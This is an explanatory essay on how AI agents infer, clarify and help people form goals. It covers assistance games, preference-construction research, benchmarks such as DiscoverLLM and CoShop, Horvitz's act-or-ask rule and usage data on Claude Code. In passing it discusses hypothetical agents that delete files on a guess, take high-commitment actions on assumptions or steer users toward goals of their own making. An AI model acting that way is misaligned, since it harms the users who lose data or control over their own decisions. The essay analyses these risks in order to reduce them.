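People guess each other's goals without such a list. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied this with a game in which observers watch a player stack lettered blocks and guess which word the player is spelling. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words, so checking them all after each move would be laborious. In their model, the observer thinks of a few words that the stack suggests, then drops those that would make the moves irrational.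 For example, a stack that reads "ink" suggests "pink". If the player then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the player would have needed the P to spell it.

The model matched the guesses of 100 people slightly better than a model that checked every word, and it matched them best when it generated only two guesses at a time. Both the people and the model were slow to drop words that misleading early moves had suggested. The word never changes in this game, so the list of candidates grows only because the observer thinks of new ones. An agent helping the cake shopper also has to deal with goals she didn't have before.

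Ma and colleagues' open-universe assistance game replaces the single hidden parameter *θ* with a set of goals whose number and content can change at every step. The game specifies the probability of each next set of goals and each next state of the world. The reward is the number of current goals the agent has satisfied.

This reward treats all goals as equally important. Suppose the shopper wants vanilla, enough cake for twelve, no dairy and a particular brand of flour. A cart that meets every goal except "no dairy" scores three out of four, the same as a cart where only the flour is wrong. In the paper's example, a goal is also removed from the set once the agent puts the matching item in the cart. That works for "buy eggs" but not for "no dairy", which must hold until she pays.

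### How GOOD works

Nobody can solve this kind of game exactly, so Ma and colleagues offer an approximation called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), for which they claim no guarantees. GOOD starts with a placeholder for any goal not yet on the list. The agent asks the shopper an open question, such as what kind of cake she wants, and she says vanilla, for twelve people.

A language model then reads the conversation and proposes candidate lists of up to eight goals each, which can include goals she hasn't mentioned. One list might describe a vanilla cake for twelve with buttercream, and another two dozen vanilla cupcakes. The model also removes lists that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive. For example, if she rules out dairy, it should remove the list with buttercream.

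Next, GOOD samples 30% of the possible pairs of candidates and asks a language model which candidate in each pair better represents what she wants, given the conversation. The winner gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points. If the model rates both as equally likely, each gets one win point, and if it rates both as equally unlikely, each gets one loss point.

The points define a Beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a success rate. With *w* win points and *l* loss points, its average is

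(w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

The agent treats a candidate as certain enough to act on if this average is at least 85% and the variance, which measures how uncertain the rate still is, is at most 2%. For example, a dairy-free vanilla cake that has won three comparisons and lost none has six win points, so its average is 7/8, or 87.5%, and its variance is 1.2%. It passes, so the agent can put oat milk in the cart. If it had lost one comparison, it would need eight wins to pass. With these settings, the variance test never changes the result, because every candidate with an average of at least 85% has a variance below 1.7%.

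The agent can ask the shopper about candidates that fall short, and it drops those whose loss score reaches five. It then starts another round, up to 30 rounds in total.

### What the tests found

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of programming task. They compared it with agents that kept no list of goals and worked from either the full conversation or a summary. Language models simulated the users and scored most of the results. In every area, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat those agents, at a somewhat higher cost per round.

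People also rated some of the results. In one version of GOOD, the language model picked the most likely candidate without comparing candidates in pairs.

| Average human rating, as a share of the maximum | Grocery cart | Robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no list of goals | 65% | 44% |
| GOOD with pairwise comparisons | 75% | 63% |
| GOOD with the likeliest candidate picked directly | 77% | 62% |

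Keeping a list of goals helped considerably, but there is no evidence here that the points and thresholds added anything. The language model that judged the same robot tasks gave the pairwise version 76% and the simpler one 48%. The human raters didn't find this gap, so the model's other scores call for some caution.

These experiments also provide little evidence about goals that change. Each simulated user had a written profile, such as that of a freelance writer who is allergic to dairy and loves vegan carrot cake, and instructions not to reveal their preferences too quickly. The profile stayed the same throughout the conversation, so GOOD was mostly uncovering unstated goals.

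### Whether win rates are probabilities

A candidate's average in GOOD measures how often it beats the others on the list, so an average of 85% doesn't mean an 85% chance that it is what the person wants. Suppose a vanilla cake and a lemon cake are equally likely, and the list also contains six implausible candidates. If the language model compares every pair, each cake beats all six and ties with the other, giving it 13 win points, no loss points, and an average of 93%. The agent is then treated as nearly certain of both cakes, even though they are incompatible and it should give each about 50%. The model that chooses the next action receives both candidates and may detect the conflict, but the averages don't show it.

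The Beta distribution also treats each comparison as independent evidence, even though the same language model makes all of them after reading the same conversation. If the model has misunderstood what the shopper said about dairy, it will probably repeat the mistake in every comparison, and the variance will shrink anyway.

Pairwise comparison seems good at ranking candidates. Ma and colleagues tested it on 30 multiple-choice questions, using possible answers in place of goals. When the candidates were rewordings of the five answers, so a correct one was always included, it ranked a correct candidate first every time. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate, or for a set of probabilities, worked 56–63% of the time. But when a model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the alternatives, because the hard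 part was getting the right candidate onto the list. Even when the ranking is perfect, the probabilities can be badly calibrated.

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method that was closer to Bayes' rule. It had a language model play a person with each possible goal and calculated how likely the model was to say what the real person had said. For example, "I'd like something sweet" is more likely to come from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. The list also included an "unspecified" goal, for which the model played a person with no particular goal. If this goal best explained what the person said, such as "I'd like something refreshing", the agent proposed new goals, which is a neat way to notice that the list is incomplete. The goals' probabilities add up to 100%, so two incompatible cakes couldn't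 both reach 85%. Their accuracy still depends on how well the model imitates the way people talk.

### Reading and correcting the list

The shopper can read a list of goals in plain language, even if its numbers are unreliable. She can see that the agent has missed her brand of flour, or that it still lists "no dairy" after her dairy-free guest has cancelled. An agent that only has the conversation gives her nothing comparable to check. Ma and colleagues report much higher interpretability scores for GOOD, but they told the judging model to count the absence of visible goals as a failure, so the agents without lists were bound to do badly. They leave testing whether people can use the list to correct the agent for future work.

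Correcting the list may not be enough, because the model that chooses GOOD's actions also reads the conversation. If the shopper deletes "no dairy", the agent could still buy oat milk because of what she said ten minutes earlier.

There is good evidence that old messages interfere in this way. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned programming, maths and other tasks into conversations in which a simulated user adds, deletes and replaces requirements. Eight recent models fully solved 58–64% of the tasks when they got the final requirements in one message, but only 18–26% after the conversations with the most changes. The drop came mainly from the changes rather than the length of the conversations. In a separate comparison, models scored 0.78 on average with a single message, 0.73 after conversations without changes, and 0.47 after conversations with the same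 number of turns that included changes.

Zhang and colleagues then had a separate model keep a list of current requirements and insert it into the conversation. When the user withdrew a requirement, this model also removed any conclusions that depended on it, much as an agent should reconsider the oat milk once dairy is allowed. On conversations of medium difficulty, the average score rose from 0.37 to 0.47. However, an ordinary recap of the conversation did about as well when it used a similar amount of computing, so the list format may not have caused the improvement. Even when given the correct final requirements, the models often failed, scoring 0.55, still far below 0.78.

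In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found the same pattern when GPT-5.5 wrote database queries. Its accuracy was 80% when it got the request in one message and 65% when the user had switched tasks along the way. Restating the user's current goal in full at every turn raised this to 75%. They also asked GPT-5.1, an older model, to state the user's current goal after each message in a set of maths conversations. It was right 96% of the time when the user had revised two details and 82% when the user had switched tasks twice. Companies have since released stronger models, which may cope better. *AgentChangeBench* (2025), a set of 315 banking, retail and airline tasks with explicit changes of goal, measures how well agents recover from a change separately from whether they finish the task. Its results differed clearly between the models of that time.

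Since models do best with a single clear message, an agent could show the person its current list of requirements after a major change, let her correct it, and then continue from the list without the old conversation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of agents that used tools to make bookings and deliveries, the loss in partial credit disappeared when the user restated all the final requirements at the end. But anything missing from the list would be lost, including limits she mentioned once and assumed the agent would remember. She also has to know what she wants before she can say whether the list is right.

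## The person has not yet formed the goal

Many psychologists think that when a choice is complex or unfamiliar, people often don't know what they want, because they form their preferences while choosing. Psychologists call this preference construction. If they are right, an agent can ask a clear question that has no answer yet.

### Why people lack ready-made preferences

Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* that because people can process only so much information, consumers often have no well-defined preferences and construct them with whatever strategy suits the task. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) add in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to work out specific preferences from more basic values, looking for cues as they do so. The owner of the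 photos may care about remembering her children's early years and dislike clutter, but she can't tell from these values whether the pictures from a trip to Spain belong in "2019" or "Holidays".

Research on design and writing supports the same view. Kim and colleagues draw on Donald Schön's studies of how professionals such as designers think, and on similar work about writers. In open-ended tasks, people find out what they need by making something and looking at it, so their understanding of the problem develops along with the solution. Kim and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, but she can't say why. When the chatbot asks what tone she wants, she isn't sure. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that is too distant. Only after several more turns does she realise that she wants an essay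 that reveals a lot about her but is emotionally restrained. She could hardly have said so at the start, because she needed to see some wrong versions first.

### Gamblers who changed their preference with the question

The classic evidence comes from gambling. If someone prefers one bet to another, she should choose it when offered both and put a higher price on it. Decision theorists call this procedure invariance, meaning that how you ask shouldn't affect the answer.

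Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tested for preference reversals on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using a professional dealer, a computer screen and a roulette wheel. The players bought their own chips, mostly worth 5 or 10 cents. Forty-four people completed 53 games, each lasting one to four hours.

In the first half of the game, players chose one bet from each pair. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average.

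In the second half, players saw every bet again and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The dealer then spun the wheel to generate an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise the player had to play it. This rule rewards honesty, because someone who names too high a price will sometimes have to play a bet she would rather have sold.

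Players chose the safer bet in 229 of 484 pairs. In 185 of those 229 cases, or 81%, they then put a higher price on the long shot. When players chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 10% of the time, so random mistakes are not a plausible explanation for the reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that a person pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and doesn't adjust it enough for the odds. The 79 chips therefore raise the price she puts on the long shot, but they matter less when she compares two bets side by side. A simpler explanation would be that players asked high prices because they wanted to keep playing, so the researchers also included bets that lose money on average. When players chose the long shot from a pair of these, they later valued it below the safer bet 76% of the time, typically by offering more to get rid of it. A wish to keep playing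 would have had the opposite effect.

*The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review of the research, describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit these reversals with better incentives and tighter controls, and were surprised to find them again. Other researchers found reversals outside gambling. When people compared cleaner air with a better computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference as they answer, rather than reporting one they already had.

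The casino experiment doesn't prove that the players had no preference beforehand. Some may have preferred the safer bet and been bad at pricing. In 1972 Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote of mental shortcuts that do an injustice to a person's "underlying system of values". Even then, an agent will infer one preference if it asks a player to choose and the opposite if it asks for prices. The players also didn't say that they were unsure. The owner of the photos might likewise ask for folders by year simply because the agent mentioned years first, and an agent using Bayes' rule would treat her request as good evidence of a goal she already had.

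### Showing instead of asking

In the photos example, an answer was worth 2.4 to the agent and interrupting her carried a penalty of 2, so the agent should ask. This assumed that she could answer. Now suppose she can answer only one time in five, and otherwise says that she doesn't know. The question is then worth

0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48

which is much less than the penalty.

The agent could instead show her two sample layouts without touching the real files. In one, all the pictures are in subfolders, and in the other, the duplicates are gone. If seeing these lets her decide 85% of the time, showing them is worth

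0.85 × 2.4 = 2.04

so it is just worth interrupting her. Asking first, and showing the layouts only if she can't answer, is a bad compromise. The agent would interrupt her twice in four cases out of five, for an average penalty of 3.6, and could gain at most 2.4.

Showing her two layouts beats asking a question by only 0.04, and that margin disappears if she finds studying the layouts more tiring than answering. The margin grows when a mistake would be worse. An agent that was about 86% sure she wanted deletion stood to gain 6.9 from an answer, because acting on the wrong goal could lose her pictures. For that agent, showing is worth 5.9 and asking 1.4.

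### Training a model to help people discover what they want

Kim and colleagues' DiscoverLLM trains a language model to do this kind of showing. Nobody can observe a real person's half-formed goal, so they built a simulated user with a tree of intents.

A language model makes a tree from a finished piece of work, such as a short story. It lists every requirement the work meets, then makes these requirements gradually vaguer and arranges them so that each vague one branches into more specific ones. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which leads to "includes a cat" and, separately, to "is set indoors". The simulated user starts with only a few of the vaguest intents. She can discover an intent only after discovering the one above it.

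She also can't ask for what she hasn't discovered. If she has discovered "pet" but not "cat", the most she can say is something like "maybe another type of pet?", and she can't answer the question "What type of pet?" If a suggestion or draft from the model includes a cat, she recognises what she wants and can say so from then on. Seeing enough related options that aren't quite right also turns an undiscovered intent into an "emerging" one, which she can hint at, and later into a discovered one.

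For each reply, the model earns

reward = (intents newly discovered) − (length penalty)

The length penalty starts once a reply passes a set number of tokens (roughly, pieces of words), and it never exceeds 1. A very long reply that uncovers two intents therefore earns 1. When no intent is uncovered, a short question earns 0 and a very long draft earns −1.

Kim and colleagues used simulated conversations to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They tested the trained models on stories, technical writing and drawings, with five turns per conversation. They compared them with CollabLLM, among others, a version of the same Llama model that other researchers had trained to work with users mainly by asking clarifying questions. The scores below are the percentages of intents discovered, excluding those that all or none of the models discovered.

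| | Stories | Technical writing | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without further training | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| CollabLLM, trained to ask | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| DiscoverLLM, two-stage training | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |

The model trained to ask did worse than the original Llama on all three tasks. DiscoverLLM did better than the original on stories and drawings but not on technical writing, which the researchers think is because it varied conventions that all such articles share. Discovering more intents didn't always lead to a better finished piece. DiscoverLLM's drawings met 37.0% of the most specific requirements, compared with 29.9% for CollabLLM, but their story scores were almost the same, at 28.4% and 28.0%.

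Simply telling a model to help users work out what they want gave mixed results. Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its score on drawings fell from 45.6 to 40.0. Qwen offered concrete options, and its score on stories rose from 35.2 to 39.0. The best version of Qwen mixed turns that offered several possibilities with turns that developed a single draft. The untrained Qwen nearly always revised one draft, even when the user's feedback was vague.

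The comparison with CollabLLM is somewhat unfair, because Kim and colleagues designed simulated users who can't answer open questions, so a model trained to ask them was likely to struggle. But DiscoverLLM also matched or beat the alternatives when they tested it with CollabLLM's own simulated users, who have clear goals. This suggests that learning to show possibilities did not make it worse at ordinary clarification.

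The study with real people is a better test of whether the approach helps. Seventy-five people each wrote a story, poem or personal essay over at least eight turns, using either the original Qwen, Qwen with instructions to help them discover their intents, or DiscoverLLM. Those who used DiscoverLLM spent less time and were more satisfied with the conversation and the writing. They were more satisfied by the third turn, while the others needed more back-and-forth. One participant said the model "anticipated what I was thinking". Others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised, and one complained that it had removed an idea when asked to adjust it.

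However, the differences were small. Of the people who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the conversation 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the original Qwen and 72% for the instructed version. The study split 75 people among the three models, so the gap between 84% and 80% is about one person. It did not include CollabLLM, so it provides no direct evidence that real people do better with a model trained to show than with one trained to ask.

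### Shopping without knowing what matters

The person writing an essay will recognise the right tone when she reads it, but sometimes seeing an example isn't enough. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a novice hiker shopping for boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects where the boots are safe to wear. A photograph of a sole won't tell her what depth she needs, so somebody has to explain it to her.

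They borrow a distinction from economics that sorts features by what a shopper needs before she can judge them. Price is a "search" feature because she can say what she will pay if someone asks. Neckline is an "experience" feature because she may need to see some examples before she knows which she likes. Fabric is a "credence" feature because she may need an explanation before she can choose between viscose and lyocell. In their model, asking a question helps her express preferences only about search features. Showing examples works for search and experience features, and giving explanations works for search and credence features.

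To check this model, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a question about one feature and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once, although 28% had said they were very familiar with sweaters. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

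The photos example uses this figure, 85%, which may be too high for a photos folder. It covers only cases where someone had decided that examples would help, and it counts any preference the person wrote down, even if she would have written something different the next day. Participants also differed in what they needed, and gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of which features to ask about and which to show.

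Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which agents recommend clothes, films or books to simulated users. Each kind of product has 100 users, each based on a real customer, and the right answer is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. The user starts out knowing only some of her preferences. The agent talks to her for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. She chooses one, judging only by the features on which she has formed a preference. The agent succeeds if she picks the right item, so it has to find that item and help her learn enough to recognise it.

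When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all of a user's preferences at the start, its top choice was the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to work with these simulated users, its success rate was 27.6%. The best result among the five models was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. No model got above 46% on films or 20% on books.

Claude's drop comes only partly from preferences the user hadn't formed, since an agent can also fail to draw out preferences she could have stated. Saracay and colleagues separated the two causes by testing users who could answer any question. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with these users and 27.7% of the time with users who needed examples and explanations for some features. This gap is the study's clearest measure of what an agent loses by relying on questions.

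The models' behaviour helps explain the gap. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm what they had already said clearly. Models often showed items but described only the features the user had already mentioned, so the user learned nothing new. They almost never offered explanations unprompted, even though their instructions summarised the theory about the three kinds of feature. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving models the user's past ratings didn't help much.

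These models are no longer the latest, and CoShop's low scores on books probably exaggerate the difficulty. Saracay and colleagues sorted features into categories using each customer's past purchases, and counted features that are rare in the catalogue as credence features. This made the author's name a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, so they can't say whose books they like until the agent explains, though real readers can. CoShop also used a language model to track which features an agent's questions referred to, and it was right only 74% of the time.

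### Discovering a goal and constructing one

DiscoverLLM and CoShop both recognize that a user may be unable to answer a good question because she hasn't formed a preference yet. But in both tests, the right answer is fixed before the conversation starts. In DiscoverLLM, a simulated user who asks for "an animal" may turn out to want a cat because the original story had a cat in it. Even if the model writes an appealing dog, she can't decide she wants the dog instead. In CoShop, the shopper's ideal sweater is the one a real customer bought, regardless of what the agent shows her.

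A person discovers a goal when the conversation reveals what she would already have wanted, and constructs one when the conversation helps settle what the goal will be. Suppose she wants her photos organized, and one agent shows her a layout by year while another shows her a layout by the people in the pictures. If she is discovering her goal, both agents should eventually lead her to the same arrangement, provided they show her enough. If she is constructing it, she may end up with a timeline after working with the first agent or an album for each child after working with the second, and be happy with either.

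Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how users discover goals, not how they construct them, and that some real users start with no direction at all. In both tests, a simulated user who has formed a preference never changes it. Saracay and colleagues say this makes their simulated users easier to work with than real ones.

Fixing the answer makes scoring possible but limits what a score can measure. In CoShop, an agent gets no credit for helping someone find a different sweater that she would have loved. Because the target can't change, the tests also can't show whether an agent is steering people towards goals of its own making.

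It is hard to say how often real people construct goals in this fuller sense. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of their 75 human conversations, which suggests that a model without reversals may be adequate for short writing tasks. However, these participants were doing a paid task that took about 15 minutes on average. Someone reorganising fifteen years of family photos has more time and more reason to change her mind. She can also construct a goal without any reversal, by adopting the first layout she sees and never considering another. To detect this, researchers would have to show similar people different options and compare the goals they end up with, much as the casino experiment compared two ways of asking.

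### Working out the goal together

In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue that agents should take a larger part in forming goals through "epistemic partnership", in which an agent helps a person notice questions that neither of them has thought to ask. They say that existing agents, even those that ask clarifying questions, mostly work within an assumed "task frame", a fixed idea of what the task involves. An agent can be well calibrated within that frame and still miss something important. For example, an agent might correctly give sorting a probability of 70% and deletion 30%, while neither it nor the owner has considered that the folder is shared with her mother, who will have trouble finding things if anything moves. Questions about sorting or deleting would not bring this up.

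An agent that kept raising such possibilities would be exhausting, and many of the possibilities would be irrelevant. Kaur and colleagues therefore argue that what an agent does should depend on how well it understands the situation. They use "commitment" to mean how consequential and hard to reverse an action is. When the agent's understanding is weak, it should explore, suggest or make changes it can undo. It should also keep evidence of its doubts visible and be ready to stop when something unexpected happens. In their view, designers have concentrated too much on how much an agent may do without asking, when the greater danger is an agent taking high-commitment actions in a situation it understands poorly.

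The sample layouts fit this advice well, since they let the owner notice a problem before any file moves. But it is hard to tell when understanding is poor. If neither the agent nor the owner has thought of her mother, the agent may have no sign that anything is missing. Kaur and colleagues present an argument without experiments, and they leave it to future research to work out how an agent should represent the limits of its understanding.

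*Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more formal approach for experts working on complex problems, such as writing software. The expert and the agent build the solution step by step, and build the objective along with it, because people revise their requirements as they come to understand a problem better. The idea comes partly from a branch of operations research that helps people make decisions involving several criteria and assumes that their preferences don't exist in advance. The agent learns from the expert's comments, comparisons and direct edits. Dutta and colleagues recognise that an agent that helps build the objective could manipulate it, and suggest requiring the agent to communicate any change clearly.

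They don't recommend this partnership for everything. They think someone catching up on email after a holiday may do better to stay in charge and hand over specific subtasks. The photos folder is probably closer to the inbox than to a large program. Its owner may need help seeing her options, but she doesn't need an equal partner in deciding what they are worth.

### Why a hidden goal can still be a useful model

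Even Dutta and colleagues represent the jointly built objective as a utility function (a rule that scores possible solutions) that the agent learns from the expert. This suggests a defence of assistance games. A designer can accept that the owner has no goal yet and still model her as having a hidden one, defined as the goal she would settle on after a good look at the options. The agent's 70% is then a forecast of what she will decide. The calculation that favoured showing her two layouts already works this way.

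Decision research gives some support to models that are false but useful. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*, a review of this research, reports that simple weighted sums predicted experts' judgements very well, even though the experts said they used much more complicated strategies. Even a model that gives every relevant factor the same weight can predict decisions well. A designer may therefore not need to know how the owner forms her preferences if the agent only has to offer her layouts she is likely to accept.

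Preferences may also become more stable with experience. Slovic notes that two teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in market experiments, where people made the same kinds of decision repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Someone who reorganises her photos every January may have a goal much like the one in an assistance game. But most people who ask an agent to tidy fifteen years of pictures have had no such practice.

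The reply works as long as any reasonable way of helping would lead her to roughly the same goal. Otherwise, there is no single outcome to forecast, because the goal she settles on depends partly on what the agent shows her. A model could still predict that she will choose whichever she sees first, the timeline or the albums. That would be enough for someone designing a marketing campaign, but the agent can't decide which to show her from that prediction alone.

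An agent can get some idea of which case it is in by trying a second approach. If the owner picks the timeline, the agent can show her how each layout would look when she is searching for a particular picture, and see whether she still prefers the timeline. If she does, the agent can reasonably treat it as her goal. If she switches, her first choice was not firm enough to justify moving thousands of files. Slovic endorses the idea that researchers who survey people's values should work like architects, who help to build something that will stand up, rather than like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. For the agent, this would mean helping her compare what each layout makes easy and hard, so that she has reasons for whichever one she chooses.

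## Acting on the likeliest reading and letting the person correct it

The owner of the photos may have turned to an agent because she had no time to compare layouts. Some designers would therefore have the agent choose a sensible reading of her request, do the work, tell her what it assumed and let her change whatever she dislikes. In their view, it should ask first only when a mistake would be serious.

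One reason to act on the likeliest reading is that a task contains many small decisions. To sort nine thousand files, the agent has to name the folders, find a place for screenshots, and decide whether to file a scanned print under the year the picture was taken or the year it was scanned. She won't care about most of these choices, but she might care about any one of them. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) call interrupting people about every such choice untenable. People can also find it easier to judge a draft, like the sample layouts, than to answer a question.

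People who get frequent requests also learn to approve them without reading, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". In August 2026 the company announced that an automated check would replace most approval requests by default in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check caught more dangerous commands in testing than manual review did. But a check for dangerous commands doesn't show whether the owner of the photos wanted folders by year.

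### A rule for acting or asking

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out when a program should act on a guess about its user's goal in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read whichever email its user had open and offered to schedule meetings. It learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar, to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

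If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected value of acting is

*p* × (value of acting if she has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if she doesn't)

Horvitz calculates the value of asking and of doing nothing in the same way. Acting is best if she has the goal and worst if she doesn't, and asking usually falls in between. So as *p* rises, the best choice changes from doing nothing to asking, then to acting. The thresholds for these changes depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window bothers someone more when she is concentrating on other work, so the program should then require a higher *p* before opening one. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds themselves.

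If asking a question lowers the payoff by 2, then with the payoffs given earlier, asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The agent with the photos should therefore act without asking only when acting is worth more than 8. Sorting is worth 2 + 8*q*, where *q* is the probability that she wants sorting, so the agent should sort without asking when *q* is above 75%. Deleting the duplicates is worth 50*p* − 40, where *p* is the probability that she wants them deleted, so the agent should delete without asking only when *p* is above 96%.

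Put more simply, the agent should act without asking when

(chance of being wrong) × (loss if wrong) < (cost of asking)

Sorting by mistake loses 8 points compared with doing the right thing, and deleting by mistake loses 50. An agent that uses the same confidence threshold for both actions, such as asking whenever it is less than 90% sure, will ask too often about sorting and too rarely about deleting.

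If the owner is busy and asking a question carries a penalty of 4, the thresholds fall to 50% and 92%. If the penalty is more than 6.9, the agent should never ask, and it would delete her pictures at 87% confidence. This alarming result comes from giving the agent only two possible actions. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is unsure. When LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week. The agent could similarly list the suspected duplicates and leave them where they are.

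Horvitz also wanted wrong guesses to cause users little trouble. If the user ignored LookOut's question, the program disappeared. If it filled in an appointment, she could edit the details before saving. She therefore saw LookOut's guesses before they took effect, while today's agents may carry out hundreds of steps before anyone reviews them.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The early 2025 version included "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec. The version dated 27 October 2025 gives an example very close to the one about the photos, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, the assistant should work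 out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions "as appropriate".

This fits Horvitz's rule, but it leaves the model to judge how burdensome a question would be and how bad a mistake would be. OpenAI revised the document again in October 2026.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models should follow a chain of command rather than decide which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. The chain is made up of the spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. For the photos, the likeliest reading would then be what the owner probably meant, even if the agent could think of a better way to organise her pictures.

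Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, distinguishes a person's immediate desires from her final goals and her unstated standards. The owner's immediate desire might be to have folders by year, and her final goal might be to find pictures quickly. One of her unstated standards is surely that no pictures disappear. Considering all three should improve the agent's first guess, although it still has to infer the last two.

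### How often Claude Code asks and people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied 500,000 sessions of people using Claude Code for real work, which Claude classified by task complexity. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. People also interrupted Claude more on harder tasks, but their interruptions were less common than Claude's questions and rose more slowly.

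Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping and interrupting into groups. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
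| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were clearly about what the person meant. Some of the 35% that offered a choice of approaches probably were too, but most of the others concerned facts, access or permission. People changed the requirements in 5% of their interruptions. That figure probably understates how often goals change, because people can also wait until Claude finishes and then ask for something different.

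A turn is the time Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A person who checks the result of a turn that short can correct a misreading before much work depends on it. But the longest turns grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45.

People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience with Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. The share of turns they interrupted also rose, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. The technology news site The Decoder played down the increase in interruptions, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene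 much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but they still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. The figures don't show whether they stopped the turns that were going wrong.

Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% of these appeared irreversible, which is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to act first and accept corrections later. However, Claude made these judgements too, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it. Tests would not catch some other kinds of mistakes, such as losing a family picture.

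The researchers suggest that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty" because it asks more on harder tasks. They add that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. How often an agent asks is very weak evidence of calibration. Suppose 20 of 100 complex requests are ambiguous, as are 10 of 100 simple ones. One agent asks about those 30. Another picks 20 complex requests and 10 simple ones at random, so on average it asks about only five of the ambiguous ones. Both agents ask twice as often on complex requests. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out what people had wanted, including in the tasks where the agent didn't ask. A well-calibrated agent may also ask rarely because mistakes would do little harm.

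### Whether people notice wrong guesses

Acting first depends on people noticing wrong guesses in time to correct them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children aged 7–9 and 6 adults. The teacher reviews the agent's steps, sees that its price matches the website and fits the budget, and tells it to buy. On arrival, the teacher owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The teacher missed this assumption because they didn't know that residency affected the price.

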